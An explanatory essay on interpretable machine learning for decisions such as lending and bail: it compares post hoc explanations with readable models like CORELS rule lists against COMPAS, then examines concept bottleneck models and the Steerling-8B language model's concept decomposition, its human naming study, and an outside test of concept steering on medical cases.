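The applicant will usually find a sentence easier to understand than a heatmap, but the sentence can clearly state a reason the model didn't use. A gradient-based heatmap at least comes from a fixed calculation on the model, even if that calculation measures the wrong thing. Nothing guarantees that a sentence the model writes about itself is connected to how it made the decision.

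A specific written explanation is easier to test than a heatmap. If a letter says "We would have approved your application without the late payment", the lender can check this by changing that entry and rerunning the model. No such test could disprove "We considered your overall financial profile", because it makes no prediction. A lender that prefers written explanations should therefore require testable claims and check them before sending the letter. The check would still not reveal a reason that the letter left out, such as the loan officer's note, unless someone thought to remove that too.

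## Can a model be built so that it needs no separate explanation?

Developers can build a model that needs no separate explanation when its decisions depend on a few meaningful facts, such as a person's age and past debts. The model can be a short scorecard or list of rules that a reader can follow, so nobody has to add an explanation and test whether it is faithful to the model. Text and pictures are harder, because the model must first turn words or pixels into meaningful facts, and that step usually takes a neural network. Recent designs make only the last part of such a network readable.

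### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues against using black boxes with post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box.

1. If the simple model matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box.
2. If it doesn't match in every case, it is sometimes wrong. A simple model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%.
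3. A person reading one explanation can't tell whether her case is in the 90% or the 10%, so she can't rely on it.
4. Developers should therefore use a model that people can read, because its own calculation is the explanation.

Even if two models always make the same predictions, they may work differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. She would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

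The second and third steps are convincing for explanations that imitate a whole model. They are weaker for a testable statement about one case, such as "the lender would have approved the application without the late payment." If the statement passes the test, it is correct, though incomplete.

Rudin makes a different objection, that statements of this kind don't help people account for facts the model lacks. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to allow for that separately. Without seeing how the score is calculated, the judge can't tell how much to adjust it, and may not know that it leaves out the seriousness of the charge.

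### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example of a readable alternative is a list of three rules. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, describes CORELS, the algorithm that produced it. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The value of λ sets how much accuracy an extra rule must add. The researchers used 0.005, so each rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of 6,217 people. A typical result was:

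1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new offence within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three past offences, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three past offences, predict a new offence.
4. Otherwise, predict no new offence.

The researchers tested CORELS on records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores before trial. They split the records into ten parts and, for each part, tested rules learned from the other nine. For COMPAS, they counted a medium or high score as a prediction of a new offence. The last row of the table is based on Rudin's supposition that people mistype 1% of the entries, and on the assumption that the errors are independent.

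| | COMPAS | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Facts needed | More than 130 | 3 |
| Correct predictions | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Chance of at least one typing error | About 73% | About 3% |

The difference in accuracy is much smaller than the variation between the ten tests. Neither method is very accurate, since predicting that nobody would be charged with a new offence would have been right 54% of the time.

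This comparison is stronger evidence against secret models than against complicated ones. Rudin believes that COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, so the result doesn't show that three rules can match a complicated model. The rule list was also trained on the same county's records, which may have helped it. But the researchers also tried eight other algorithms on the data, including random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. None was significantly more accurate than the rules.

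The rule list is not necessarily fairer than COMPAS. It also wrongly predicted new offences more often for Black defendants than for white ones, although it didn't use race. The paper suggests this is because Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had more past offences (an average of 4.4, against 2.6 for white defendants). Leblanc points out that reading a model shows exactly how it uses harmless-looking facts, but isn't enough to certify that its results are fair. Reading the model does give critics specific rules to dispute.

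### Must a readable model be less accurate?

Rudin argues that developers can get a readable model without giving up accuracy, at least for data made up of meaningful facts, although many researchers assume otherwise. She criticises a well-known chart from the US defence agency DARPA that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and isn't based on any data.

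Rudin's evidence includes a 2018 competition run by the credit-score company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered a readable model that added up the effects of different facts, and they won one of the prizes. She reports that black boxes had no advantage on FICO's data. Similarly, Bücker and colleagues found that complex models did only slightly better than a scorecard on home-equity applications.

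Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. A limited set of data usually isn't enough to identify one best model, so many different models will be almost equally accurate. Researchers call this group the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular task.

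The evidence is weaker for pictures and text. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes changing the networks instead of abandoning them. One design classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but not whether it matched them by colour, shape or texture.

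For lenders, the answer probably depends on the data they have. A scorecard is a serious alternative to a black box if the lender has a few dozen facts about each applicant, but it may not be if the lender has years of individual transactions, where Bücker and colleagues expected machine learning to have a clearer advantage. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. A regulator could then see how much accuracy the black box adds. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists.

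### What "inherently interpretable" leaves open

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model's inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise", and that models described this way should face the same tests of faithfulness as post hoc methods. Their example is attention, which some researchers accepted as inherently interpretable before experiments such as Jain and Wallace's cast doubt on that view.

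The warning matters less for the three rules than for a network with one readable component. Anyone can apply the rules by hand and get the model's prediction, but the network's prediction may depend heavily on its other components.

A simple type of model can also become unreadable when it has too many terms, as Lipton pointed out about linear models. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. She criticises older algorithms for producing 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. A large model can still give short explanations of single decisions. A decision tree with hundreds of branches might apply only six conditions to a particular applicant, so she could understand why she was refused even though nobody could grasp the whole tree.

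Doran and colleagues object that rules show how a model reached a decision but not why, and that objection applies here too. A 19-year-old man with no past offences can see that the first rule's prediction is based only on his age and sex, but he can't see why the age limit is 20 rather than 19. Rudin acknowledges this by distinguishing between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works.

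The choice of rules can also be partly arbitrary. In about three of the ten tests, CORELS added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three past offences, so its prediction for a 24-year-old man with two past offences would depend on which records it had learned from. He could read either list of rules, but he couldn't see from either one that a similar list gave the opposite prediction.

A black box leaves the same questions open and also hides its rules, so these objections are no reason to prefer one. A defendant who knows that the court's model counts his sex against him can argue that it shouldn't.

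### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model extends this approach to data that people can't easily summarise in a table. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. A network first estimates how strongly each named concept is present in the input. A simple formula then computes the decision from those estimates alone. Developers need training examples labelled with both the right concepts and the right decisions.

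Suppose a lender's network reads an applicant's bank statements and estimates three concepts on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender refuses anyone with a total above 3.

| Concept | Estimate | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Frequent overdrafts | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Regular saving | 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 |
| **Total** | | | **3.3** |

The applicant can see that irregular income counted most against her. If she proves she has a steady job but is paid once a term, a loan officer can change the value for irregular income from 0.9 to 0.1. The total falls to 0.9, and the lender approves the loan.

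But only the second step is readable. The applicant can't see why the network rated her income as irregular, and the rating may reflect something besides her income, a problem researchers call concept leakage. If training rewards the network for accurate decisions, the "irregular income" estimate may come to carry information about her postcode as well. The label would then be misleading, even though the arithmetic would still be exact.

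A fixed list of concepts can't cover all the information a model needs, especially if the model generates text. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues therefore added a second channel alongside the named concepts, to carry information that the concepts don't capture. People may not be able to interpret what passes through this channel.

### How Steerling-8B works

Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, applies this design to general text. Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and described it in full in an August paper by Madsen and colleagues. The model generates text by filling in blanks, several tokens at a time.

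The developers first needed concepts for the model to learn, so they used another language model to tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program then grouped similar tags. The developers discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, mostly topics, of which 38% belong to science and 8% to medicine. A smaller program then labelled the training text with these concepts.

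Steerling's transformer layers produce a hidden state in the usual way. Before the final layer, a concept module rebuilds this hidden state as the sum of three parts, and the score for each possible next token splits in the same way:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept's contribution is its activation, a number between 0 and 1, multiplied by a learned weight for how strongly that concept favours the token. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the contributions add up exactly to the token's score.

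Suppose a lender asks Steerling about an application, and the model's next word will be either "refuse" or "approve". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Source | Score for "refuse" | Score for "approve" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept: late payments | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Named concept: consumer credit | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.9 | 0.6 | +1.3 |
| Remainder | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
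| **Total** | **5.0** | **2.4** | **+2.6** |

The last column shows why the model chose one word instead of another, which an attention map does not. Miller thinks people usually ask this kind of question. But half of the difference here comes from concepts without names.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that Steerling has about 100,000 of these unnamed concepts. On held-out text, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the contributions to the scores. This figure doesn't show how much of an answer people can read, because it includes the unnamed concepts. In the example, all concepts together account for 94% of the score for "refuse", but named concepts account for only 56%. The developers also train the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out, so the small share that no concept accounts for is partly a result of this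 training.

Guide Labs has started to examine the unnamed concepts, and *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. Naming such a concept after training is a post hoc interpretation and needs the same checks as any other.

### What the design costs

Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs. This is a good result for a model with less training, but the models also differed in their data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance.

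A better test is to train the same kind of network with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this for two kinds of language model, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as scale increased. With more training, the named concepts also became more accurate and easier to separate from the unnamed ones. The module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters and would make up less than 1% of a much larger model's. These results are evidence against a steep trade-off between accuracy and readability, but only for the part of the computation that the module covers.

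### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model named the concepts, so the names might sound sensible without matching anything that people would recognise. Guide Labs tested this in two stages. For each concept, a program listed the words most strongly associated with it:

lift = how common the word is in text with the concept ÷ how common it is in all text

In the first stage, nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They named each list they judged and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a single concept. They gave 55% of the lists a 4 or 5, and 17% a 1 or 2, meaning the words seemed incoherent. In the second stage, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

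| Source of the name | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The language model's names were therefore at least as good as people's own. But the study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library, and tested only whether the names fitted words from the training text. Participants didn't see any of Steerling's answers, so the ratings don't show that the concepts help anyone understand a decision.

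The concepts are also mostly topics, which limits what an applicant can learn from them. "She has never paid late" and "she has often paid late" might both activate the concept "late payments". If she saw a high contribution from that concept, she would learn that the topic mattered, but not which of the two records the model had attributed to her.

### An outside test

The evidence so far comes from the developer, but Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the February release independently in *Interpretability without actionability*. They used 400 descriptions of patients and messages from them, some of which called for urgent care, to see whether changing relevant concepts could correct the model's mistakes. If the named concepts drive the model's answers, changing relevant ones should help more than changing random ones.

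Adjusting Steerling's concepts did not reliably correct its mistakes. On the 200 cases written by a doctor, the model initially missed 85 dangerous situations and caught 47. Of the several adjustment strengths tested, switching off the 20 concepts most relevant to each danger worked best. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

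Basu and colleagues conclude that the named concepts contribute almost nothing, partly because 99.92% of their activations were below 0.01. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 33,732 concepts it still leaves about 27 active, which seems reasonable for a short medical text.

The test also used a model that could barely do the task. Before any changes, Steerling flagged 35% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so there may have been little medical judgement for the concepts to control. Basu and colleagues identified warnings by searching its answers for keywords, which could miss some correct ones. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that people can correct a decision because they have an exact breakdown of its score.

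Guide Labs defines inherent interpretability only in terms of specified questions, such as how much each concept contributed to a token, and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole of Steerling. Madsen and colleagues' conditions for faithfulness apply to the answers to those questions. The transformer layers that determine which concepts are active remain a black box. A refused applicant could learn that "late payments" raised the score for "refuse" by exactly 2.0, but not why the model applied that concept to her. To find out whether this information helps, researchers would have to show people such breakdowns for some applications and ask them to predict Steerling's decisions on others.
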